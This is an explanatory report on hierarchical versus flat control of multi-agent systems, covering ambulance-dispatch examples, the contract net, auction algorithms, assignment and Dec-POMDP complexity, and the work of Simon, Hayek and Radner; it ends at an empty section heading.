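# Hierarchical versus flat control of multi-agent systems

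## What hierarchical and flat control mean

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. An agent is anything that observes part of a situation and chooses actions, such as a delivery van, the controller of one traffic signal, a warehouse robot, or a program built on a language model. Agents that serve a common purpose need a way to decide who does what. Under hierarchical control, a planner assigns each agent a task, and the agent works out how to do it. Under flat control, no agent has authority over another, and the agents divide the work among themselves. Researchers were building both kinds of system by about 1980. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) described nine families of organisation, from strict hierarchies to markets, and reported general agreement that no single one suits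 every situation.

The global objective is the one measure by which people judge the whole system, such as the average time from an emergency call to an ambulance's arrival. A role is a standing responsibility that limits what an agent attends to and does, but lets it choose its own actions within that limit. "Cover the north bank" is a role, while "fetch the patient at 12 Mill Lane" is a task. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model teams, also distinguishes roles from tasks. The planner is the agent or program that assigns roles to others. Builders of language-model systems usually call it an orchestrator. According to *InconLens* (2026), it normally splits a user's request into intermediate goals, hands the pieces to specialised workers, follows their progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

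### Five designs for one ambulance fleet

A town divided by a river with one bridge might have six ambulances. The global objective is to minimize the mean response time over all calls. Two decisions recur all day: where idle ambulances should wait, and which one should go when a call comes in. *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* (2022) treats these as separate problems.

Under central control, one dispatch program makes both decisions for all six vehicles. It tracks every vehicle's position and every open call, finds the best arrangement it can, and sends ambulance 4 to wait at the bus station and ambulance 2 to Mill Lane.

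Under hierarchical control, the planner assigns roles instead. Three ambulances cover the north bank, two cover the south bank, and one carries patients between hospitals. Ambulance 2 then picks its own waiting place in the north and takes the northern calls that it can reach soonest. The planner changes the roles when the pattern of calls shifts, for instance by moving a northern ambulance south before a football match. *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* similarly uses hierarchical planning to split a large allocation problem into smaller regional ones. This makes the computation far simpler than planning the whole fleet at once, while still accounting for how neighbouring ambulances depend on each other.

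Under flat control, no one assigns calls or waiting places. Every ambulance hears each call and announces how soon it could arrive, and the one that can arrive soonest takes it. This is close to the contract net, a protocol in which agents bid for announced tasks. Ambulances choose where to wait by following local rules, such as staying a mile from the nearest idle ambulance. In the extreme case, the agents are independent and do not communicate at all. Each ambulance hears the calls and drives to the one it judges best, so two may respond to the same call.

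Mixed control keeps the planner but lets the lower levels refuse, trade or reroute work before they refer it upward. Ambulance 2, short of oxygen, can turn down a northern call and pass it to a southern crew on the bridge. The ambulance refers the call to the planner only if no swap works. Manufacturing engineers call one form of mixed control holonic, after Arthur Koestler's word *holon* for something that is both a whole and a part of a larger whole. Horling and Lesser explain that a holon has only partial autonomy, since the system would be a strict hierarchy if holons had none and an unorganised group if they had complete autonomy.

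Published studies use these words in other ways, which causes much confusion. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls a team "centralized" when an orchestrator divides the work among agents that then reason and use tools on their own. This is hierarchical control by the definitions above. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) classes the contract net as centralised because a manager awards each task, but this report counts it as flat because agents choose which tasks to bid for. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) lists central, hierarchical and decentralised planning as the three main approaches in emergency response, but many experiments include only a central controller and some form of independent or bidding agents. If the central controller performs worse in such an experiment,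 the result is weak evidence about hierarchical control.

Some designs also fall between hierarchical and flat control. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of mixtures of an orchestrated team and a flat one, using the same five agents and the same language model throughout. At one end of the range the orchestrated team handles the whole request, and at the other the flat team does. In between, a coordinator splits the request into pieces and sends each piece to one team or the other, with a probability that the experimenters set. In five of six test settings, some intermediate mixture had a higher average accuracy than both ends. This is weaker evidence for mixing than it appears, because there were thirteen intermediate mixtures and only two ends, with two or three runs of each, so the best of the thirteen had a fair chance of winning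 by luck. The intermediate mixtures also had the benefit of the coordinator splitting the request, which the ends did not.

### Authority, information and communication

An organisation chart shows who gives orders to whom. It does not necessarily show who knows what or who talks to whom, though readers often assume it does. Authority is the right to assign roles or tasks. Information is what an agent knows when it chooses. Communication is the set of channels over which agents may send messages. A designer can set each of these separately, so Moore puts control, information flow and communication structure on separate axes.

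The Incident Command System, the standard US scheme for running an emergency response, is hierarchical in authority and flat in communication. FEMA's *Formal Communication* requires formal channels for giving and receiving work assignments, asking for more resources, and reporting progress on assigned tasks. Other information about the incident may pass up, down or sideways without restriction. FEMA's *Informal Communication* adds that nobody may assign work over those open channels. Similarly, the crews in the river town could freely warn each other about a flooded road, but only the planner would decide who covers which bank.

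Systems with the same network shape can also give the central node quite different authority. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the independent agents all send their results to one aggregator, and the orchestrated agents all exchange messages with one orchestrator, so both networks are stars. The aggregator only joins the results without comparing them, while the orchestrator divides the task, monitors progress and checks what comes back.

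Agents can have a lot of information in common while exchanging few messages. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) describes copies of one language model that each had to choose a goal. All the copies had the same information about their surroundings, and they exchanged their rankings of the goals once. When their choices clashed, each copy worked out a resolution on its own. The copies agreed 96.6 percent of the time when the model was a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and 99.0 percent when it was a larger version. Identical copies probably agree more easily because they tend to reason alike, so a group of different models might agree less often.

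*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) uses "independent" more loosely. It simulates four defenders keeping intruders out of a protected region. The "independent" team is the bidding team with the auction messages switched off, so its members cannot bargain but still act on sightings that teammates send them. A strictly independent team would not share sightings either, and might well do worse.

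Economists had made a related distinction decades earlier. *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (Malone, 1986) summarises the team theory of Marschak and Radner, in which a designer chooses an information structure and a decision function. The information structure determines how members perceive and pass on information, and the decision function determines what each member does with the information it receives. The best pair gives the team the highest payoff after subtracting the cost of communicating and deciding.

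### Fixed and changing roles

Roles can be fixed or can change during the work. When they are fixed, each agent's responsibilities are set before work starts. ChatDev, one of the systems in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, organizes its language-model agents like a small software firm, with predefined roles that run from planning through coding to testing. Clear boundaries leave the agents little to negotiate and make it easier to find out which one was responsible when something fails. But fixed roles don't adapt when conditions change. If one of the two southern ambulances breaks down at noon, the south bank is left with one vehicle while three stay in the north.

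Changing roles would send one of the three across the bridge. Everyone then has to learn that it has moved, and the agents (or the planner) must keep reassessing the work, the resources and what the others are doing. This adds coordination overhead, which is worthwhile only if roles change at the right pace. *Learning from My Partner's Actions* (2019) shows this in robot teams where a "speaker" conveys what it knows through its movements and a "listener" reads them. Teams that alternated the two roles rapidly did better than teams with fixed roles, whatever the number of obstacles, but teams that alternated too slowly did worse than those that never switched. All these teams were decentralised, so changing roles does not require a planner.

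### The arguments for and against a planner

The main argument for a planner is its wider view. Suppose two northern ambulances are both heading to Mill Lane while the south bank has nobody free. Each crew has chosen sensibly from what it knows, and only someone who knows all six positions can see the conflict and the gap. Horling and Lesser describe the agents higher in a hierarchy as having this more global view. They also note a matching weakness in the contract net, where an agent that awards a task may tie up a scarce bidder that another agent needs more. Bidding does solve part of the problem. In the simulation by Ullah and colleagues, an auction among equals removed duplicate commitments, such as two defenders chasing the same intruder. Gaps are harder for bidders to fix, because a task that nobody has announced attracts no bids.

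The main argument against a planner is that it acts on late, summarised reports, and that many agents depend on it. Raw data from a large group would overwhelm the top agent in a hierarchy, so agents lower down condense it and can lose necessary details. If the top agent fails, its replacement has to rebuild the information it held. A planner can also do harm while running normally. *DynaHMRC* (2026), which compares a central language-model planner with robots that plan locally, describes a run in which the planner misjudged the team's progress and every robot stood idle. A larger failure occurred in London in October 1992, when the ambulance service's computer-aided dispatch system collapsed. More than one ambulance reached the same incident while others took hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

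### What to measure and what to hold fixed

Malone compared forms of organisation by their production, coordination and vulnerability costs. For teams of agents, these correspond to performance in normal conditions, coordination overhead (the messages, computation and time spent organising the work) and performance under disturbance. In the river town, these would be the mean response time on an ordinary day, the radio traffic per call, and the mean response time when the radio mast or the planner is down.

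Performance under disturbance should be judged by both its level and how far it has fallen from normal. Independent ambulances lose nothing when the radio fails, because they never used it, but they may still be the slowest fleet every day. Ullah and colleagues report both measures for teams of defenders trying to stop intruders. Their commander sets every defender's task once a second, which is closer to central control than to a hierarchy with standing roles. Across four network conditions, intruders got through in 32 percent of episodes against the commander's team, 29 percent against the independent team and 15 percent against the bidding team. Bursts of lost messages, false reports from one defender and short radio range each raised the intruders' success rate against the commander's team by 10 to 18 percentage points, while the rate against the bidding team changed by at most 5 points.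 The direction of the effect on the commander's team is clear enough, though the 18-point increase has a confidence interval from 1 to 36 points.

Flat teams also incur coordination overhead. Kim and colleagues measured overhead relative to a single agent doing the same task and found 58 percent for independent agents, 263 percent for flat teams that debate, 285 percent for orchestrated teams, and 515 percent for orchestrated teams whose members also message each other.

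In *The Price of Governance*, Yu (2018) uses two numbers to weigh performance against communication overhead. The "price of anarchy" is the share of the best central performance that a looser design gives up. The "price of monarchy" is the looser design's communication as a share of what fully central control uses. Suppose central control reaches 90 calls in 100 on time and needs 1,000 messages a day, while a looser design reaches 81 and needs 200. The price of anarchy is (90 − 81)/90, or 0.1, and the price of monarchy is 200/1,000, or 0.2. Whether the looser design is worth using depends on the function that combines the two numbers, which the user has to choose. Yu then varies the size of the group under each supervisor, from one agent to all of them, and looks for the size with the lowest combined value.

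These measurements reveal little about control unless the agents, information and computing budget stay the same across designs. If only the planner's fleet has traffic cameras, its better results may come from the cameras rather than the planner. More computing can also improve decisions under any design. Malone therefore assumes the same products and tasks, equal costs of operating the workers, and equal difficulty in deciding what needs doing. Kim and colleagues gave every design identical prompts and tools and matched the maximum number of total iterations, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

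Information is the hardest of these to hold constant, because gathering it in one place is a large part of a planner's purpose. A reasonable rule is to give every design the same sensors and let the design determine where the readings go. *TeamGym* (2026) deliberately varies information across three conditions. In the first, one model receives all the relevant facts. In the second, several agents receive the same facts split among them. In the third, those agents receive longer source documents containing their facts. The second and third conditions have the same communication structure and resource budgets, so a difference between them reflects the work of finding the facts.

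Some comparisons of hierarchical and flat control leave out the work of assigning tasks, which a hierarchy has to do. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with preassigned coding tasks to teams whose members claimed tasks for themselves. Relative to one agent, the preassigned teams had a median speedup of 1.36 times, while the self-organising teams were slower than a single agent, at 0.88. But the researchers had fixed the assignments in advance, so the result shows the advantage of good assignments without the time and messages that a planner in a working hierarchy would spend making them.

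Strict experimental controls can also remove a difference that matters in practice. Ullah and colleagues paused their simulated world whenever a language model was generating a response. A call took a median of 2 seconds, but the simulation advanced by only a tenth of a second. This kept response times from deciding the outcome, but real intruders would have kept moving for the full 2 seconds.

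## Theory of assigning roles under one objective

The simplest mathematical model of role assignment has n agents and n roles, and every agent takes exactly one role. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost to the global objective when agent i holds role j. In the river town, this could be the total waiting time in area j if ambulance i covers it. Let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if agent i holds role j and 0 if it does not. The assignment problem is to choose the xᵢⱼ so as to

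minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every agent i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every role j.

Trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical. Six agents can fill six roles in 720 ways, but 20 agents can fill 20 roles in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Exact methods avoid this search by using the structure of the problem. If agents could split their time between roles, the problem would become a linear program that always has a best solution in which no agent's time is split. The standard exact algorithms take time that grows, at worst, with the cube of the number of agents. In *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts*, Yavlovich, Agbaria and colleagues (2026) solved random problems exactly on a desktop computer with a graphics card, taking about 5 milliseconds for 512 agents and 11 seconds for 16,384. They used a neural network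 to guess a good starting point for an exact solver, and at the largest size this took roughly half as long as a common solver. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022) gives a method that is faster in theory, with a running time that grows almost in proportion to the number of possible agent–role pairs. Computing time will therefore seldom limit a planner that knows the value of every agent–role pair and whose objective is the sum of those values.

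### Roles that interact or last

The formula assumes that the cost of one agent's role does not depend on which agents hold the other roles. This fails if, for example, two crews often hand patients to each other and so ought to wait close together. The quadratic assignment problem covers such cases. It assigns each of n facilities to a different location, and its cost is the sum, over all pairs of facilities, of the flow between them times the distance between their locations. For the ambulances, the flow would be the number of handovers between two crews.

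This change makes the problem far harder. The problem is now NP-hard, which means that no one knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in n, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Even guaranteeing an arrangement within some constant factor of the best is NP-hard. According to *QUADS* (2026), researchers first solved a well-known test case with 30 facilities in 2000, using the equivalent of seven years on one workstation. As of November 2026, 28 cases in the standard collection still lacked a proven best solution, the smallest with only 35 facilities, though heuristics may well find good arrangements for them.

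When roles last, each assignment also affects later ones. Sending ambulance 2 to Mill Lane answers one call but leaves fewer ambulances on the north bank for the next. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward. If one controller always sees the current state, it can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Six ambulances that could each be in any of 100 places have a trillion joint positions, and including patients in the model adds more states.

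### A planner with an outdated map

A small example shows what a planner can gain from seeing all the costs, and what it can lose when one of them is wrong. Two responders, A and B, are free, and two incidents need one responder each. The travel times in minutes are:

| | Incident 1 | Incident 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responder A | 4 | 5 |
| Responder B | 5 | 12 |

Suppose that the responders follow a nearest-first rule and deal with incident 1 first. A is closer and goes there, which leaves B to drive 12 minutes to incident 2. The total is 4 + 12 = 16 minutes. A planner that considers both incidents together sends A to incident 2 and B to incident 1, for a total of 5 + 5 = 10. A gives up one minute so that B can save seven. (The nearest-first rule would also have reached 10 if incident 2 had come first, so part of its loss is bad luck in the order of calls.)

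Now suppose that a fallen tree blocks A's road to incident 2, so that the trip takes 30 minutes, and the planner has no data on the blockage. Its plan then takes a total of 30 + 5 = 35 minutes. The nearest-first rule still takes 16, because it never sends A down that road. If the tree is there with probability p, the planner's average total is 10(1 − p) + 35p, or 10 + 25p, which is below 16 only when p is less than 0.24. More generally, if good plans take G fewer minutes than the nearest-first rule and bad ones take L more, the planner saves time on average when its error rate is below G/(G + L). Here G is 6 and L is 19.

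The threshold applies to a planner that ignores the risk. A planner that accounted for how often trees fall would estimate A's average trip at 5 + 25p minutes and switch to the 16-minute plan once p passed 0.24. On average, it would never do worse than the nearest-first rule. If it also asked A about the road, it could choose the 10-minute plan when the road is clear and the 16-minute plan when it isn't, for an average of 10 + 6p minutes. With p at 0.1, asking lowers the average from 12.5 minutes to 10.6.

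Local rules can also suffer from bad data. If the tree had blocked B's road to incident 2, the nearest-first rule would have sent B down that road, and the planner would not have. The example also compares central control with only the simplest kind of flat control, in which agents neither bid nor negotiate. Neither system has standing roles, though the same arithmetic would apply if the columns were areas to cover rather than incidents.

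### The contract net

Agents can bring their local knowledge into the decision by bidding. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out the best-known scheme. An agent with a task to hand out becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a brief description of the task, who may bid, what a bid must contain, and a deadline. Each eligible agent ranks the announcements it has heard and, when idle, bids on one. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task as soon as a satisfactory one arrives, or after the deadline if none has. The winner, called the contractor, does the work and reports the result. It may also split the task into parts and announce those, becoming a manager itself. These manager and contractor roles last only as long as the work does, so the design stays flat.

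Suppose the responders use this protocol and someone announces incident 1 first. A bids 4 minutes, B bids 5, and A wins. Only B is then free to bid on incident 2, so the total is 16 minutes. Announcing incident 2 first gives a total of 10. If A knows about the tree, the total is 16 in either order, because A bids 30 minutes for incident 2 and loses it to B. Bidding thus prevents the 35-minute mistake, but the protocol can still miss the best joint plan because it awards one task at a time. When incident 1 comes first, the protocol also takes seven messages before either responder reports back: two announcements, three bids and two awards.

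Smith considered several trade-offs between the number of messages and delay. Bids were binding and an agent could have several open at once, so one agent might win two tasks and queue one while another agent stood idle. Allowing winners to refuse would have required at least one extra message per contract. Allowing only one open bid would have made agents wait for deadlines to pass before bidding again. Smith judged that the protocol suits tasks that can be divided into parts that need little global information and are large enough to justify the negotiation. Smith argued these points from the design and demonstrated the protocol on a simulated network of vehicle-tracking sensors, but did not measure it against a planner.

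### Auctions with prices

A price on each task can correct the contract net's dependence on order. Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, describes a family of such auctions that began with work in 1979. In terms of travel times, the main version runs as follows:

1. Every task starts with a price, for example zero.
2. An agent without a task adds each task's price to its own travel time and picks the task with the lowest sum.
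3. It raises that task's price by the gap between its best and second-best sums, plus a small fixed amount ε.
4. It takes the task. If another agent held the task, that agent loses it and must bid again.
5. The auction ends when every agent has a task.

With ε at 0.4 and A bidding first, the clear-road case takes three bids:

| Bidder | Time plus price, incident 1 | Time plus price, incident 2 | Takes | New price |
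|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 5.0 | Incident 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 6.4 | 12.0 | Incident 1 | 7.4 |
| A | 11.4 | 5.0 | Incident 2 | 6.8 |

The total is 10 minutes, the same as the planner's. B can raise the price of incident 1 further than A can because B's alternative is seven minutes worse, while A's is only one minute worse. If A knows that its road to incident 2 takes 30 minutes, it opens by raising the price of incident 1 to 26.4. B then prefers incident 2, and the auction ends after two bids with a total of 16 minutes, the lowest possible with that road blocked.

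The auction requires each agent to send its bid to the others. A planner that asked both responders for their current travel times would also arrive at 10 and 16, using two replies and two orders. In this example the auction does better than the misinformed planner because it uses what A knows, and either form of control could do that if the agents reported what they knew.

The auction's total travel time is at most nε above the lowest possible. Step 3 ensures that, at the final prices, each agent's time plus price is within ε of the lowest sum available to it. Summed over all n agents, the auction's times plus prices therefore exceed those of any other assignment by at most nε. Both assignments use every task once, so the prices cancel and the same bound applies to total travel time. If all the times are whole numbers and ε is less than 1/n, as with two responders and ε = 0.4, the gap is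 a whole number less than one, so it must be zero and the assignment is optimal.

The guarantee holds only if a complete assignment exists, costs are additive, and agents bid according to their real estimates. It applies relative to those estimates, which may be wrong. If A did not know about the tree, the auction would choose the 35-minute plan, just as the planner did. Late messages are less of a problem in principle, since Bertsekas notes that the algorithm remains valid when agents run it asynchronously.

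The auction may be slow, however. When several agents compete for a smaller number of tasks that they value about equally, they raise prices in tiny steps, which Bertsekas calls a price war. Suppose three agents want two tasks worth 100 each, and a third task is worth nothing. With a minimum price increment ε of 0.3, small enough for an exact answer, the auction needs roughly 330 bids. Setting ε to zero does not help, because the agents may then take the same tasks from each other forever. One remedy is to begin with a large ε and repeat the auction with smaller ones, starting each round from the last round's prices. Another is to let the competing agents detect the impasse and raise all disputed prices together, but Bertsekas considers this cooperative method less suited to distributed computation.

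### How much a team can lose without a planner

Vehicles usually take on several tasks in sequence, and they may be able to communicate only with their neighbours. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm for this setting. Each vehicle builds a list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that raises its score the most. It then exchanges winning bids with its neighbours and gives up tasks for which another vehicle has bid more. Choi, Brunet and How proved that, under certain conditions on the scores, the fleet settles on an assignment without conflicts, and that there is a limit to how far its total score can fall below the best possible.

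The main condition is diminishing returns, meaning that a task adds no more value to a list than it would have added when the list was shorter. If this holds and extra tasks never reduce a list's value, a greedy procedure that always makes the most valuable addition reaches at least half of the best possible value. The proof adds to each agent's greedy list the tasks that the best assignment would have given that agent. The enlarged lists are worth at least as much as the best assignment. No added task contributes more than the greedy procedure gained from that same task, because the procedure could have given it to that agent earlier, when the agent's list was shorter. The additions are therefore worth at most the greedy total, so the best assignment is worth at most twice that total. When the vehicles agree about the situation, the bundle algorithm produces the greedy assignment, so it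 has the same bound.

The factor of two limits how much value is lost, but it does not limit increases in a quantity to be minimized, such as travel time. Suppose that reaching an incident is worth 20 points minus the minutes of travel. In the clear-road example, the nearest-first rule then earns 16 + 8 = 24 points, more than half of the joint plan's 30. If B is instead 1,000 minutes from incident 2, the joint plan still takes 10 minutes, while the nearest-first rule takes 1,004. The guarantee may therefore be no help to an ambulance service that measures performance in minutes.

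The assumption of diminishing returns also fails in ordinary routing, where a second call in a distant street adds little travel once a vehicle is going there anyway. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tests robots that bid on groups of neighbouring tasks instead of single ones. Their median result was 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the shortest total travel than that of robots using the bundle algorithm. Both designs are flat, so better bidding recovered some of the loss without a planner. In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), satellites' scores also break the assumption, and the designers adjust the bids so that the satellites can still reach agreement. Even then, the satellites could not have scheduled their observations in time if they had waited for the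 algorithm's stopping condition.

The choice of objective matters as much as the method. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) tests three flat methods with ten targets, varying how many tasks a robot may claim at once. With perfect communication, raising the limit from 1 to 12 in one version of the bundle algorithm cut total effort by 19 percent, but the team took 46 percent longer to finish. The other two methods showed the same pattern. A higher limit lets one robot handle a cluster of targets efficiently, but leaves its teammates with less to do.

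The price of anarchy measures a different loss, the one that arises when each agent chooses for itself. In its original form it divides the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible cost. A Nash equilibrium is an arrangement in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The 16-minute arrangement in the clear-road example is an equilibrium even if both responders care only about the total time. If A alone switches to incident 2, nobody attends incident 1, and if B alone switches, nobody attends incident 2. Only a joint swap reaches 10 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 16/10, or 1.6. A planner can order the swap, and an auction can bring it about through prices.

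Yu ran two simulations of the trade-off between this loss and the burden of communication. In one, 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid try to settle on a common convention. Each square block of agents has a supervisor that collects its members' choices, compares results with other supervisors and steers what the members learn. Larger blocks brought more agreement, but most of the improvement came by the time blocks were eight agents wide. Yu combined the prices of anarchy and monarchy into a "price of governance", the square root of the sum of their squares, and seven-by-seven blocks did best on this measure. In the other simulation, 900 people decide each night whether to visit a bar with room for 540. Supervised groups overcrowded the bar less often than unsupervised people, and a single supervisor for everyone did better still.

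These results support some supervision over none, but the best block size depends heavily on how Yu measured communication. Yu used the distance between agents and their supervisor, after noting that central and decentralised designs may exchange almost the same number of messages. If Yu had counted messages instead, full central control could look much better. The supervisors also push their members towards one shared behaviour, so the simulations do not test a planner that assigns different roles to agents.

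### Planning for agents that see different things

In all these models, agents either know the relevant costs or can tell each other. Finding the best plan becomes much harder when agents act over time, see different parts of the situation and cannot freely share what they see. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, modelled this case as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It extends the Markov decision process by giving each agent its own observations, whose probabilities depend on the state and on all agents' actions. An agent's policy maps its observation history to an action. The problem is to decide whether some set of policies, one for each agent, earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps.

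Bernstein and colleagues compared three cases:

| Who decides, and what they see | Complexity of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| One controller that sees the full state (MDP) | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One controller with partial observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete: probably not solvable in polynomial time |
| Two or more agents with separate observations (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete: certainly not solvable in polynomial time |

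The last class probably requires doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. This is because an agent cannot plan from its own observations alone. A single controller can summarize everything it has seen as a set of probabilities over states and use that summary to choose its next action. Agent A cannot do this, because its best action also depends on what B will do, which depends on what B has seen. A's policy must allow for every history B might have had, and B's must do the same for A, so the planner has to choose both complete policies together.

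The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its square without knowing the other agent's square. The agents lose a point if the two tiles break the rules, for instance by clashing when the squares are neighbours. They can guarantee that they lose nothing only if their policies together describe a valid tiling of the entire grid. The grid can be exponentially larger than the problem's description, because a square can be identified with a few binary digits. With three or more agents, the difficulty persists even when their combined observations reveal the exact state.

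These results don't show that flat control is worse than hierarchical control. The easier cases in the table have one controller that receives all the observations, so the comparison shows the value of sharing information rather than authority. If agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, they could act as one controller. Bernstein and colleagues also assume that a central planner computes all the policies beforehand and that only the execution is decentralised. A hierarchy whose subordinates see things that the planner doesn't faces the same problem.

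The result also concerns the worst case and the exact optimum. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, report that guaranteed approximations are in general just as hard. But they identify classes of problem that are much easier, some of them solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty depends mostly on whether one agent's actions affect another's situation or observations. Two rovers that explore separate ground and see only their own positions are largely independent, but not if both can push the same boulder or if one rover's flashlight changes what the other sees. If the agents are independent in every respect and the reward is a sum of their separate rewards, the problem splits into one ordinary MDP per agent.

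This offers a theoretical case for roles. A planner that gives agents responsibilities with few points of contact could turn a very hard problem into several easier ones, but it would rule out plans that need close cooperation between agents with different responsibilities. A designer could make the same division once and leave a flat team to do the work, so the argument supports dividing the work well more than it supports having a permanent planner. Planning is also easier when agents are similar. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) sorts agents into groups of interchangeable members and tracks only how many in each group follow each policy. The effort then grows polynomially with the number of agents instead of exponentially, as long as the number of groups, the time horizon and the sets of actions and observations stay fixed.

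## Models of what a hierarchy costs and how it fails

A planner gains most from dividing work into responsibilities that seldom interact. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each group of parts are strong, while those between groups are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach about the same temperature within a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature.

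In the short run, each group behaves almost independently. In the long run, it depends on the other groups only through their aggregate state, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature. The same property would let the river town's planner work from summaries. If crews on each bank swap calls all day but seldom cross the bridge, the planner needs to know little more than how many ambulances are free and how many calls are waiting on each bank. If crews cross constantly, the planner also needs to know where each ambulance is, so dividing the town by bank does little to reduce the information it needs.

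Simon found such systems common in nature and in human organisations, though rare among all the systems one could imagine. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of the paper, thought the assumption was a little optimistic, because links between groups are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. For example, even if ambulances rarely cross the bridge, a crossing matters a great deal when it takes the south bank's last free ambulance.

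Simon also argued that grouping limits the damage from interruptions, using a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the phone rings. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit in hand. With a 1 percent chance of interruption per part, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (Counting the work in Hora's successful attempts as well gives about 2,000.)

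Neither argument requires a boss. Simon's "hierarchy" covers any system of parts within parts, including systems in which no part is subordinate to another.

### Knowledge that stays local

A planner also has to find out what is happening inside each group. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that some of the most useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central authority because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. For example, a report that four ambulances are free omits that one is stuck behind a locked gate. Hayek concluded that planners must leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

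Hayek argued against central planning of a whole economy, which is closer to central control than to hierarchical control. His argument has less force against a planner that assigns roles, since a crew assigned to the north bank still chooses its own streets. Hayek also granted that people on the spot need some information about the wider system, and thought that market prices supply it with little communication. When tin becomes scarce, its users can start saving it as soon as they see the higher price, without knowing what caused the shortage. The prices in Bertsekas's auctions do the same for tasks. Hayek's case for local decisions rests mainly on the need to adapt quickly to change, so it is weaker where conditions are stable.

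### The time it takes to read reports

Even a planner that received every fact would need time to read them all. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as information processors of limited capacity and measured efficiency by the number of processors and the delay between receiving information and implementing a decision.

Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive at once, and that reading one report or summary takes one step. A single centre needs 1,000 steps. In a three-level tree where every node reads ten items, 100 nodes at the bottom read all the reports in parallel in 10 steps. Ten nodes above them read the summaries in another 10 steps, and the top node finishes after 10 more. If sending a summary takes no time, some possible arrangements compare as follows:

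| Arrangement | Readers | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| One centre reads everything | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ten nodes read 100 reports each, and the top reads ten summaries | 11 | 110 |
| Three levels, with ten items per node | 111 | 30 |
| Ten levels, with two items per node | About 1,000 | 20 |

The first ten extra readers provide most of the gain. Moving from three levels to ten takes about 900 more readers and saves only ten steps.

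The tree reaches the same answer as the single centre only if summaries combine without losing anything that matters. Totals combine this way, because the sum of ten subtotals is the exact total. Dodds, Watts and Sabel (*Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, 2003) object that adding numbers, the case Radner analysed, is trivially easy to divide, but most modern firms and public agencies face ambiguous problems whose definitions change while people work on them.

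Averages can hide information that a planner needs. Suppose four patients on the north bank have waited 4, 4, 4 and 20 minutes, and four on the south bank have waited 8 minutes each. The average is 8 minutes on both banks, so a planner that receives only averages sees no reason to send help north. Adding the longest wait to each report would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of that beforehand. Even then, the planner could not find a good swap between two ambulances, because that requires their individual travel times.

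Summaries are also out of date by the time they reach the top. In the three-level tree, a bottom node can act on its own ten reports after 10 steps, while the top node must wait 30. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that the best hierarchies become smaller and more decentralised internally as the environment changes faster. The model also limits their size, because delays and administrative costs add up until the top office's work is worth less than it costs.

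A tree of readers moves information and could do so without a chain of command. Radner suspected that the reasons for hierarchy in firms are often more sociological and psychological than economic. Cukrowski (1995) disputes this in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* and gives an economic explanation based on decreasing returns to scale in information processing.

### Malone's comparison of hierarchies and markets

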